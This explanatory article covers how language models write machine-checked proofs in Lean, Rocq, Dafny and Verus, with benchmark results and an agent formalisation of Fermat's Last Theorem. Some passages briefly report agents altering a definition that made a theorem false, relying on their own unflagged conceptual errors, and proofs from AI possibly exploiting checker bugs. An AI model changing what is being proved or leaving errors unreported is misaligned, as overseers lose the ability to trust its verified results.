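# Large language models in formal verification and theorem proving: uses, reliability limits and the dispute over them

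## What is a machine-checked proof, and why add a language model?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program meets a precise description of what it should do. Such a proof covers every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs someone tries. The proof is written in enough detail for software to check each step, and mathematicians use the same software to check proofs of theorems. The field goes back at least to 1972, and for most of its history a small number of specialists wrote the proofs by hand. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write them too.

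A machine-checked proof starts from a formal specification, which states in a language with exact rules what a program or theorem must satisfy. To prove that a program meets its specification, people use one of two kinds of tool. In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), a person or a model writes a proof, and a small part of the software called the kernel checks it. Trust in the result depends on the kernel. An automated verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, requires less writing. The programmer annotates the code, and the tool turns the code and annotations into logical conditions. It then passes these to a solver, a program that searches for values that would make a formula true.

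### A small function and its proof

The absolute value of a number is the number without its minus sign. In Dafny, a function that computes it can look like this:

```
method AbsoluteValue(n: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= 0 && (r == n || r == -n)
{
  if n < 0 { r := -n; } else { r := n; }
}
```

The line that begins with `ensures` is the specification. It is a postcondition, the part of a specification that states what must be true of a function's result. Here, `r` must not be negative and must be either `n` or minus `n`. The code is between the braces.

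The proof has two cases. If `n` is negative, the code returns `-n`, which is positive and is one of the two values the postcondition allows. If `n` is zero or more, the code returns `n`, which is not negative and is the other allowed value. Every integer falls into one of these cases, so the postcondition always holds.

In a proof assistant, somebody has to write those steps down, and the kernel checks that each one follows from the definitions and the earlier steps by a rule of logic. In Dafny nobody writes them. The tool produces a condition equivalent to

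$$(n<0 \Rightarrow -n \ge 0 \wedge (-n = n \vee -n = -n)) \;\wedge\; (n \ge 0 \Rightarrow n \ge 0 \wedge (n = n \vee n = -n))$$

and the solver looks for an `n` that makes it false. If there is none, Dafny accepts the function. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, works the same way. As Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, points out, it does not check a proof itself: it accepts a function when the solver Z3 answers "unsatisfiable" to every query, so the verdict rests on the solver and on the translation into queries.

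Neither tool checks whether the postcondition was the right one to write. Dafny's getting-started guide illustrates this with the same function. If the postcondition requires only that the result be zero or more, the correct code passes, but so does code that ignores its input and always returns 0. The weak postcondition also leaves Dafny unable to prove even that the absolute value of 3 is 3, because Dafny analyses a call using the function's postcondition and not its code.

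### Finding a proof and checking one

No general method exists for finding proofs. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, call theorem provers "often large and ugly" and trace this to results of Gödel and Turing. They explain that no prover of bounded size is general enough, so developers keep adding features until it handles the theorems they care about. A proof checker only has to confirm that one of a short list of rules permits each step.

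Philipp gives a proof small enough to follow by hand. It shows that no choice of true or false for x and y meets all four of these conditions: (1) x or y; (2) x or not y; (3) not x or y; (4) not x or not y. The proof adds two lines. Line 5 is "x", with the hint "1, 2". If x were false, line 1 would force y to be true, and line 2 would then fail. Line 6 is a contradiction, with the hint "5, 3, 4". Line 5 makes x true, so line 3 forces y to be true, and line 4 fails. The checker looks up the lines in each hint, in order, and never searches. On an industrial problem, a solver may need hours to find the lines, but the checker still checks each one by following its hint.

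That difference is why the author of a proof can be unreliable, or even hostile. Appel and colleagues had in mind a computer that receives a program from a stranger, along with a proof that the program will never execute an illegal instruction or touch memory outside a given range. To check the proof, the recipient needs the axioms of the logic and the statement of the theorem from a trusted source. The proof itself can come from the stranger, because a bad one fails the check. Everything that must be right although nobody has proved it is called the trusted base. Appel and colleagues kept theirs below 2,700 lines of code, of which 1,865 spell out the safety statement, mostly by describing how the processor executes its instructions. So even with about the smallest useful checker they could build, most of the code that had to be trusted defined what the theorem meant.

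A language model can write the proof for the checker to verify. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if the model "hallucinate[s] nonsense", because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model will have to try again. Lean's reference manual, however, classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", a label for code that tries to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and recommends stricter checks for them than for a colleague's honest attempt.

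Proof assistants guard against errors in their own checking in one of two ways, which Paulson (2022) compares in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*. Rocq keeps the complete low-level proof, so anyone who distrusts the system can write an independent checker for it. Lean allows this too. Its creator, Leo de Moura, told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that users can export their proofs to several checkers, two of which have now been proved correct themselves. Isabelle follows a design that Robin Milner devised in the 1970s, after long proofs had filled the memory of a machine that could address little more than a megabyte. It performs each step but keeps only the resulting theorem, and the programming language ensures that only the kernel's inference rules can create an object of the type "theorem". Neither design rules out a soundness bug,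 which lets the checker accept a proof of a false statement.

### Why verification stayed rare

Checking proofs has taken little effort for decades, but finding them took a lot of work. The usual example is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the core of an operating system, the part with full control of the hardware, cut down to a minimum (it is unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel). In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used Isabelle to prove that the microkernel's 8,700 lines of C behave as an abstract specification requires.

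The proof connects three layers. The top layer is 4,900 lines of Isabelle that describe the effect of each request a program can make to the microkernel. The middle layer is a more detailed executable specification, and the bottom layer is the C code. Neighbouring layers are linked by a proof of refinement, which means that for every step the lower layer can take, the upper layer can take a matching step that preserves the relation between the two layers' states. Most of the effort went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts about the microkernel's data that every operation must preserve. One invariant is that only the idle thread is ever in the idle state. In the first of the two refinement steps, invariants took 80% of the effort.

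Designing and writing the microkernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 and, with its libraries, ran to 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Kleppmann calculates that this comes to 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work for every line of C. The second figure is a little high, since 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and general libraries. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives the verified code as 7,500 lines of C, so the other 11 person-years come to about a third of a person-day per line. Klein and colleagues expected that a second microkernel would need only 6 person-years of proof. But changes also took effort to re-verify, about a person-year for one new feature that touched less than 5% of the code.

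CompCert, the other standard example, is a compiler, a program that translates source code into the instructions a processor runs. Its correctness matters to other proofs because most verification applies to source code, and a compiler bug can undo the guarantee without anyone noticing. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy proved in Coq that if CompCert produces code, that code behaves as the source program prescribes. The work took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, of which 14% define the compiler's algorithms and 76% are the correctness proof. That is between five and six lines of proof per line of compiler, a much lower ratio than seL4's, partly because Leroy wrote the compiler in Coq's own programming language and so needed no extra logic to connect code with specification.

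Leroy also avoided some proofs. One stage of the compiler has to assign variables to a limited number of processor registers so that no two variables in use at the same time share a register. The usual method is a heuristic that is hard to prove correct. Leroy left it unproved, wrote a simple program that checks each assignment for conflicts, and proved that program correct instead. If the heuristic makes a mistake, compilation stops. The same separation of finding from checking works when a language model proposes a proof and a proof assistant checks it.

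Both projects succeeded, but few companies copied them. Kleppmann's explanation is that the proofs require PhD-level training, and his "wild guess" is that perhaps a few hundred people in the world can write them. He adds that for most systems, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them. The developer would also have to pay for the proofs, even though users bear much of the cost of the bugs.

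### What a language model adds

A language model can do the expensive part of formal verification, which is writing the proofs. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) writes, "The obstacle has always been cost", and argues that AI is making proof practical at scale. He created Lean, so he has an interest in the answer, but his argument does not depend on Lean. Writing proofs is slow, specialised work, but a machine can check the results instantly without a human judge. This suits a language model, which is cheap to run and often wrong but can try again. Kleppmann makes the same argument and expects verification to become mainstream as a result.

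A second motive is that models now write programs faster than people can review them. If a model delivers a proof along with its code, a reviewer can read only the specification, which is usually shorter. De Moura describes a shortcut for writing the specification, which is to use a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification of a fast one. The model then has to prove that the two programs always give the same answer.

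### What has to hold before "verified" means "does what we want"

An accepted proof shows that a formal statement follows from a set of axioms. Concluding from this that a program will behave well in use takes four more steps, all of which must be correct.

1. The checker is sound, so it accepts no proof of a false statement. In Lean or Isabelle this depends mainly on the kernel. In Dafny or Verus it depends on the solver and the translation.

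2. The statement is faithful, meaning that it matches what people had in mind. The postcondition that let a function always return 0 was not. Formal proofs, the seL4 project warns, "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

3. The proof concerns the program that runs. An integer in Dafny can be of any size. In the 32-bit integers that many programs use, the lowest value, −2,147,483,648, has no positive counterpart, so the same absolute-value code, carried over unchanged, can return a negative number. The seL4 proof of 2009 covered the C source and took the compiler on trust; on some processors a further tool now verifies the compiled code. CompCert's parser, assembler and linker had no proof when Leroy described it.

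4. The assumptions about the program's surroundings are true. The list in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes working hardware, correct start-up code, about 340 lines of correct hand-written assembly on ARM processors, and no device that overwrites the microkernel's memory behind the processor's back. The proof that secrets do not leak leaves out leaks through timing.

People who have built such systems worry least about the checker, though they were judging proofs that people had written in good faith. Leroy says a bug in Coq is probably the least of his concerns, and the formal description of the programming languages is perhaps the most delicate one. The seL4 project tells anyone uneasy about its proof to worry about the assumptions instead.

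## How do language models write formal proofs, and how often do they succeed?

In Lean and Rocq, a proof is usually a script of tactics, short commands that each replace the current goal with simpler ones. Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025), in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, walk through a textbook example, the theorem that k + 0 = k for every natural number k. In Rocq the script can look like this:

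```
Lemma plus_zero (k : nat) : k + 0 = k.
Proof.
  induction k as [| j IH].
  - reflexivity.
  - simpl. rewrite IH. reflexivity.
Qed.
```

The theorem k + 0 = k needs a proof by induction because Rocq defines addition by recursion on the first number. It can reduce 0 + k to k, but it cannot simplify k + 0 while k is a variable. The `induction` tactic splits the goal into two cases. In the first, k is 0, both sides reduce to 0, and `reflexivity` closes the goal. In the second, k is `S j`, the number after some j, and Rocq supplies the hypothesis `IH` that j + 0 = j. `simpl` turns the left side into `S (j + 0)`, `rewrite IH` replaces j + 0 with j, and the two sides match. After each tactic, Rocq displays the remaining hypotheses and goals as text that a language model can read.

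### Guessing the next step

The first systems had a model suggest one tactic at a time and searched over the suggestions. For the theorem above, the model might suggest three first tactics. `reflexivity` fails, so the search drops it. `induction k` leads to a proof. `destruct k` makes the same two cases as `induction k` but supplies no induction hypothesis, so it leads back to the original problem, now written j + 0 = j. Each tactic that runs adds a branch to a tree, where the model suggests further tactics, and the search ends when a branch has no goals left.

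*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, traces this line of work from OpenAI's GPT-f to Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. The branches of a proof search multiply quickly, so AlphaProof used a second network to estimate which unfinished proofs were worth pursuing. Together with a geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

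AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the choices that led to rewarded attempts more likely. The reward is one if the proof checker accepts the proof and zero otherwise. A proof with one bad line therefore gets the same reward as gibberish, and the model learns nothing from a theorem if every attempt fails. To get around this, AlphaProof kept training during the test on the specific problem it was trying to solve.

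Provers now seldom use tree search over single tactics, but developers still train them with reinforcement learning. Yao lists several open provers that are trained this way and use the model's own reasoning in place of the search. ByteDance trained Seed-Prover 1.5 to call tools as it works, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

### Writing the whole proof at once

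A simpler method is to have the model write the complete script in one answer and run the checker only at the end. Bayazıt and colleagues tested this with one try per theorem and no feedback. They took 187 theorems from hs-to-coq, a project that translates Haskell programs into Rocq, and 579 from Verdi, a framework for distributed systems whose networks may reorder or drop messages. They gave each theorem to five models from 2024 and 2025. In the setting with the most context, the models also received everything above the theorem in the file, plus the outside definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used.

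The best model proved 51.9% of the hs-to-coq theorems and 30.6% of the Verdi theorems. Without the file and the list of lemmas needed for the proof as context, OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 51.9% to 27.8% on hs-to-coq and proved 7.8% on Verdi. That list gives the model help it would not have with a new theorem, because nobody yet knows which lemmas the proof will need. However, o4-mini reached its best Verdi score with the file alone.

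Success fell as proofs got longer. Some of the models' longer Verdi proofs matched the originals exactly, which suggests that the models had seen them in training. Others were clearly new. o4-mini proved one theorem in four tactics, where the human proof took 29, by applying the theorem just before it, which was its contrapositive. GPT-4o-mini sometimes got stuck repeating a single tactic.

Retrying hard problems from scratch helps surprisingly little. *LEAP* (2026), a paper on an agent framework from Google, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and a specialised Lean model on the twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam Competition, a notoriously hard contest for undergraduates. Each model had 128 tries at every problem, writing the whole proof each time, and neither solved any. But when Moalla, Rammal and colleagues put Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop with Lean in *h1* (2026), it solved all twelve with one run per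 problem, at about $7 each.

### Repairing a proof from its errors

The loop gives the model the error message. Suppose a model has to prove 0 + m = m + 0 in Rocq, and `plus_zero` is not in the library.

1. The model tries `reflexivity`. Rocq rejects it with the error that it cannot unify `m + 0` with `0 + m`, meaning that computing does not make the two sides identical. The left side reduces to m, so the right side must be the obstacle.
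2. The model tries `rewrite plus_zero`, on the guess that such a lemma exists. Rocq answers with a different error: it has no lemma of that name.
3. The model states the lemma itself, above the theorem, and proves it by induction with the script shown earlier.
4. It then submits `rewrite plus_zero. reflexivity.` The first tactic turns m + 0 into m, the second closes the goal, and Rocq accepts the proof.

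*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 verified a short Rust program that reverses the digits of an integer. The program keeps two numbers, the remaining input and the reversed digits so far. For 123, they go from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and finally (0, 321). Most of the work is finding a loop invariant, a fact that holds before and after every pass of the loop. The model's invariant was that neither number is negative and that finishing the reversal from the current pair always gives the expected answer. Lean accepted the proof at the third official check, after about two minutes and 150 lines. The problem's reference proof, which the model had not been shown, used nearly the same invariant.

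In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025), an expert in formal methods describes using the coding agent Claude Code to formalise an old research paper in Lean. The agent, a model that can run programs and edit files by itself, would build the file, read the errors, work out what might be wrong, change the proof and build again. Lean's strictness makes it tedious for people to use, but gives an agent unusually detailed feedback. That feedback did not prevent every failure. Sometimes the agent tried much the same fix again and again. The more serious failures were rarer. The agent made conceptual mistakes that caused no build error, wrote them into its comments and later relied on them.

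Models can succeed more often by using the verifier's error messages to repair a failed proof than by making independent attempts, but weaker models may not benefit. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust, each with a specification, a correct program and a proof for the verifier Verus. In one task, the model is given the specification and program and must add the annotations that Verus needs. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 20.5% with ten independent tries and on 48.5% with ten rounds of repair. The small model GLM-4.7-Flash stayed at 2.5% regardless of the number of rounds.

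Yao found a larger effect in Lean, on a benchmark for "vericoding", where the model receives a formal specification and writes both the program and its proof. When the benchmark came out in 2025, the pass rate for Lean was 27%. Yao ran newer models on 423 of its tasks:

| Setting for GPT-5.4 | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning switched off, no tools, five rounds that each start a fresh conversation | 24.6% |
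| Reasoning, library search and one continuous conversation, ten model calls | 60.3% |
| The same, fifty model calls | 95.0% |

Every row uses the same model, GPT-5.4. With reasoning off, it did barely better than GPT-5 had done on the same tasks in the original evaluation (22.5%), so a model can score far below its ability in a bare set-up. However, Yao changed three things at once between the first two rows, so we can't tell from the table how much each one mattered. Moalla and colleagues isolated the effect of tools. On 100 Putnam problems, Gemini 3 Flash solved 69 with all the tools and 49 without those for searching the library, testing proof fragments, and looking up definitions and goals. Restoring any one search tool, or the fragment tester, recovered most of the loss.

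Serbanuta and colleagues have since translated the specifications and programs from VeriContest's proof task into Lean, producing 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. Lean accepted 944 of the proofs at the first official check and the rest within seven checks, although the agents could also run Lean freely between checks. The team makes the verifier, so it has a stake in the result, but Lean's kernel checked each proof.

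Opus 5.5 also attempted the original Verus task, on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten rounds. GPT-5.5 had solved 13.82% of the whole benchmark at the first attempt, so both the newer model and the repair rounds contributed to the higher score. Some of the Verus score may reflect memorization, since the reference proofs had been public since May 2026. No Lean proofs of these theorems existed before, but remembering an invariant from a Verus proof could still have helped the model write the Lean proofs.

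### Hammers, lemmas and shared plans

Proof assistants had automation long before language models. The strongest general kind is the hammer, which Kaliszyk (2026) describes in *Formalization and Automated Reasoning in the Age of LLMs*. A hammer takes the current goal, selects library facts that look relevant, and translates the goal and facts into the language of an automatic prover. If that prover finds a proof, the hammer rebuilds it inside the proof assistant, where the kernel checks it as usual.

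If `plus_zero` is in the library, a hammer should prove 0 + m = m + 0 immediately. Without it, the hammer will normally fail, because it searches known facts and does not usually state a new lemma or choose an induction. A language model can do both, and it can also change a definition that has made the theorem false, as Claude Code did at one point in the Galois project.

Early models struggled with the detailed steps that hammers handle well. Bayazıt and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5 failed on 520 of the 579 Verdi theorems. It often chose induction correctly but got the details of each case wrong. The gap between language models and hammers is easy to overstate. Bayazıt and colleagues picked out three especially neat proofs by newer models, and the hammer CoqHammer could also prove two of those theorems.

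Kaliszyk's team used language models with Isabelle's hammer, a tool that searches for proofs automatically, to formalise a topology textbook. ChatGPT wrote the theorem statements and a skeleton of each proof, with the placeholder `sorry` at every nontrivial step. Isabelle accepts `sorry` provisionally, so the team could check that the steps fitted together before proving them. Claude then ran the hammer on the placeholders in bulk, replaced those it could with proofs, and split the remaining steps into smaller ones. This produced 693 proved statements in 19 active days.

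Placeholders also let agents divide the work. A lemma can be used once it is stated, so one agent can prove the main theorem from it while another proves the lemma. The statements form a graph, with a link wherever the proof of one uses another. Goedel-Architect draws up this graph first, gives the lemmas to separate agents, and can revise the plan up to 16 times in one attempt. If a lemma turns out to be false or too hard to prove, everything that depends on it needs another route.

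Agents can also be organised through a market instead of a fixed plan. Kaliszyk, Chad Brown and Josef Urban tried this with four agents on the rest of the topology textbook. The theorems carried bounties in play money, and an agent could post a smaller bounty on any lemma it wanted proved. It could also pay a tenth of a theorem's bounty to reserve the theorem for a day. Agents posted 709 units of new bounties. The agents that posted them collected 279 units, other agents collected 114, and most of the rest stayed open. By a rough comparison, the four agents together wrote 39,000 lines a day, while a single agent wrote 7,000. One agent had nearly finished a 3,716-line proof without reserving the theorem when another completed the proof and took the bounty.

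Researchers disagree about whether a model needs any of this structure. Moalla and colleagues, who work at Meta, built h1 to do without it. The model edits one file, Lean checks every edit, and after a rejected submission the model continues from a summary of what worked and what failed. The model isn't instructed to plan or to split the theorem into lemmas, though it may do so. Using the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 598 of 672 Putnam problems with a single run per problem. With the same model, Goedel-Architect solved 597 as the best of four runs, at a higher estimated cost and with proofs in ordinary language to start from.

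The team compared h1 with a more structured system on 707 problems and found two that only the structured system solved. Yao's results are more mixed. A search that branched between whole agent conversations used fewer tokens and solved more tasks of medium difficulty, but a single uninterrupted agent did better on the hardest tasks.

The h1 results hold for proofs that fit in one file. Moalla and colleagues accept that larger efforts, such as the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, need parallel agents that share intermediate results. They would let the agents decide how to share them.

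### Competition problems and harder ones

PutnamBench, the source of those 672 problems, shows how fast this has moved. When its makers presented *PutnamBench* in 2024, none of the methods they tested solved more than 1% of it. The leaderboard of January 2026, which appears in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), still had old and new methods side by side:

| System | Method and budget | Solved, of 672 |
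| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Loop with ten tool calls | 28 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Whole proofs, 1,024 tries | 47 |
| Hilbert | Splitting into subgoals, 1,840 tries on average | 462 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Model trained to call tools, ten processor-days per problem | 581 |
| Aleph Prover | Agent, up to $1,400 per problem | 668 |

The top entry, the 99.4% that Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) announced on 6 January, is out of date. On 25 August the company reported solving all 672 problems, after correcting 28 whose formal statements were wrong. The prover used an average of 18 lemmas and 2,538 calls to Lean per proof, and one proof took 37,061 calls. Five systems had reported full scores by the end of September, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026). h1 with GPT-5.5 solved 670 problems in single runs and the other two with further attempts.

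PutnamBench no longer separates the best systems, except by cost. Its problems are also old, and natural-language solutions to them may be in the models' training data. But systems also do well on newer contests. h1 solved all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released before the contest. The method also works outside Lean. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved ten of the twelve problems in Rocq.

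Scores drop above competition level. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 proved 90 of 100 algebra problems at or beyond the level of doctoral qualifying exams, and 78 of 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled informally. It proved 14 of the 23 theorems in FormalQualBench, which are also at qualifying-exam level.

### Specification, code and proof together

The benchmark scores so far come from tasks that supply the formal statement. VeriContest also has an end-to-end task, in which the model receives only the problem description in English and must produce the specification, the program and the proof. Xie and colleagues gave ten models one try at each task. Four of them scored as follows, in per cent:

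| Model | Program from description | Specification from description | Proof, given both | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.51 | 57.16 | 13.82 | 6.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.14 | 22.56 | 12.92 | 3.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.43 | 27.24 | 12.52 | 3.58 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.50 | 0.40 | 4.57 | 0.20 |

The last column is low mainly because the model has to get three things right on the same problem. If GPT-5.5's failures were independent of one another, its end-to-end rate would be

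$$0.5716 \times 0.9751 \times 0.1382 \approx 0.077$$

or 7.7%, close to the 6.76% that Xie and colleagues measured. For Opus 4.7 the same calculation gives 3.3%, against 3.58%. With perfect proofs, it gives about 56% for GPT-5.5 and 26% for Opus 4.7. That is only a rough guide, because in the end-to-end task a model proves things about its own program and specification, which may be easier or harder than the given ones. Still, now that Opus 5.5 can prove nearly everything in the benchmark when it has the statement, the specification looks like the tighter limit.

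Specifications are harder to repair, because a wrong one produces no error message for the model to work from. To grade specifications, Xie and colleagues required the precondition (the condition on the inputs) to be provably equivalent to an expert's, and tested whether the postcondition accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. In normal use, no expert version is available for this comparison.

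Models also had trouble working from formal specifications. When GPT-5.5 wrote programs from the specification instead of the English description, its success rate fell from 97.51% to 77.44%. A common error was copying types that exist only in Verus specifications into the executable code.

On the same benchmark's LeetCode problems, *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports an end-to-end rate of 7.79% for its own pipeline, against 5.51% for GPT-5.5 and 1.88% for Opus 4.7. The pipeline divides the job among seven agents that run on Opus 4.7, writes and repairs proofs in Dafny, and converts the result to Rust. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 alone come from Xie and colleagues and are for a single answer with no repair. Vempaty and colleagues say that the difference in budgets rules out a matched comparison, so the fourfold gain over Opus 4.7 alone cannot be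 credited to the division of labour.

The best end-to-end evidence on agents with a full repair loop comes from another benchmark, *CLEVER* (2025), which has 161 small programming problems in Lean. The model reads a description, writes a specification, and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, with ten minutes per problem, the best methods completed one of the 161 problems.

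Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran the benchmark again with three agents. Under the benchmark's own rule, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 completed up to 59 problems, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 56, and an agent running the open model Kimi K2.5 completed 35. Claude rarely failed because it could not find a proof. More often, its specification was not equivalent to the reference, usually because the reference was wrong. The benchmark's makers have accepted that 80 of their 161 references are wrong.

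Sosso and colleagues therefore also counted a success whenever the specification was a defensible reading of the description and the agent proved its program correct against it. Claude Code succeeded on 151 of the 157 feasible problems by that count, or 96.2%. The figure of 59 is surely too low, since it excludes cases where agents disagreed with faulty references. The figure of 151 is weaker evidence because the agents themselves judged which specifications were defensible, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgements. They left out four problems that were impossible as set. Two of these were impossible because they depended on open conjectures, one about the Collatz sequence and one about prime Fibonacci numbers.

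## What have they proved and formalised in mathematics?

Mathematicians use language models to write machine-checked versions of two kinds of proof. The first is a proof that people already have and usually believe. The second is a new proof that a model has found and that perhaps no human has read closely. Formalising a known proof teaches people little about the theorem, but it shows how much existing mathematics the models can handle. When the proof is new, the machine check may be the main reason to believe the result.

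### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Wiles had announced a proof in 1993, but two months into checking it, a reviewer asked a question that exposed a gap, which Wiles took a year to repair. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, began formalising a proof in Lean with five years of funding. He promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s.

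In August 2026 a small team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had Claude formalise a complete proof in 11 days. According to Anthropic, dozens of agents generated about six billion tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The agents used a general-purpose research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. People occasionally set priorities, with remarks such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", but they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem.

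The proof assumes a counterexample and derives a contradiction. From a solution aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, with p a prime, one can write down an equation called the Frey curve:

$$y^2 = x(x - a^p)(x + b^p)$$

Wiles's argument, completed with Richard Taylor, shows that this curve is modular, meaning that it corresponds to a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then shows that there must also be a modular form of a much more restricted kind, but none exists. Ribet's theorem applies only if a certain structure attached to the curve does not break into smaller pieces, which follows from work by Barry Mazur. The agents had to formalise all of this, mostly from a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. Buzzard notes in *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, that the new argument works only for primes from 17 upwards. An earlier Lean project had already covered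 a class of primes that includes all the smaller odd ones.

### How the agents divided the work

The first attempts failed because the agents, after some early success, soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Those attempts produced about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate. The team then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, who works at Anthropic, had designed with colleagues at Columbia University.

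Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that when agents fill in placeholders in a shared set of files, their edits interfere with each other, and a change to one file forces Lean to recompile every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed. The Prove2Me platform therefore stores each theorem's statement separately from its proofs, and nobody can alter a statement after publication. A proof is a file that declares a theorem called `solution` with exactly the same statement and no placeholders. It may import other statements on the platform, including ones not yet proved.

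Chen and colleagues give the example of a theorem that if someone picks more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube, at least one picked corner has √n or more picked neighbours. The proof file derives the theorem from four imported lemmas, mostly about matrices, which other agents can prove later. An agent can also submit a proof that a statement is false. For Fermat's Last Theorem, this produced a graph with the theorem at the top and the unproved lemmas at the edge, so every agent could see what remained. Each statement also had a plain-language description so that agents could search for results to reuse.

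DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab that built the platform, takes the success as evidence that the environment agents work in matters as much as the model. Its evidence is a before-and-after comparison of its own platform, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the graph. The comparison is consistent with what Moalla and colleagues concede about projects of this size.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day record of the run, shows the agents making many mistakes about the mathematics and the schedule. On the fifth morning, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. Agents also wrote false lemmas. Lean's kernel won't accept a proof of a false lemma, but agents can waste days trying to find one. Other agents therefore usually checked that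 a statement was true before anyone worked on it.

These reviews were fallible too. About an hour and a half before the end, one agent withdrew its approval of a lemma after another agent objected. The first agent had assumed that two maps must be equal if multiplying both by the same number gives equal results. That isn't always true. On a clock face, for example, 3 and 9 are different hours, but doubling either gives 6.

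### Checking the finished proof

Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved at about 10 pm on 17 August, but the platform checks each proof on the assumption that the lemmas it imports are true. Because it checks one proof at a time, this check alone would not catch two lemmas that are each proved from the other. In their report that night, the agents called the theorem "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

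The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. A day later they built everything as a single Lean project, in which a circular argument cannot compile. The build fails if the final theorem depends on a placeholder or on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones, which Mathlib also uses. Roughly, these axioms allow one to treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, pick an element from any non-empty collection, and treat related objects as equal when forming a new type from them.

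The team then checked the proof with two outside tools. Comparator confirmed that the statement matched one in a reference file that imports only Mathlib, and replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel. Nanoda, a separate implementation of the kernel written in Rust, also accepted every declaration. Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator himself on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him.

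That is unusually strong evidence, partly because the theorem's statement takes one line and mentions only whole numbers. A reader can see what the agents proved without studying any of the definitions they invented for the proof.

Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of the theorem, and he writes that mathematically the formalisation "tells us essentially nothing". He is excited because, if agents can formalise thousands of pages of literature in 11 days, they could soon check new research as it appears and expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but never written down. His own project continues because it follows a more modern proof, adds general definitions to Mathlib and is meant to produce a document that people can explore.

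The agents' version is a poor substitute for that. Anthropic later asked Claude to compare the two, and Claude listed many weaknesses. The agents proved the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and others only in the special cases they needed, and the project's documentation warns against citing any of them as the general theorem. They also proved each statement in isolation, which made the work easy to divide but led to a lot of repetition. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The proof therefore contains less mathematics than its 13 million lines suggest.

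Fermat's Last Theorem is the largest of several cases. Chen and colleagues report that volunteers took about 18 months to formalise a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, while a group of AI agents formalised a 500-page graduate textbook on combinatorics in about a week. Lean's timeline for March 2026 lists a formal proof of the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions, made with the Gauss system, and the company Axiom has since announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Such work is also becoming affordable for individuals. Anthropic researchers with three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

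### New proofs that models found

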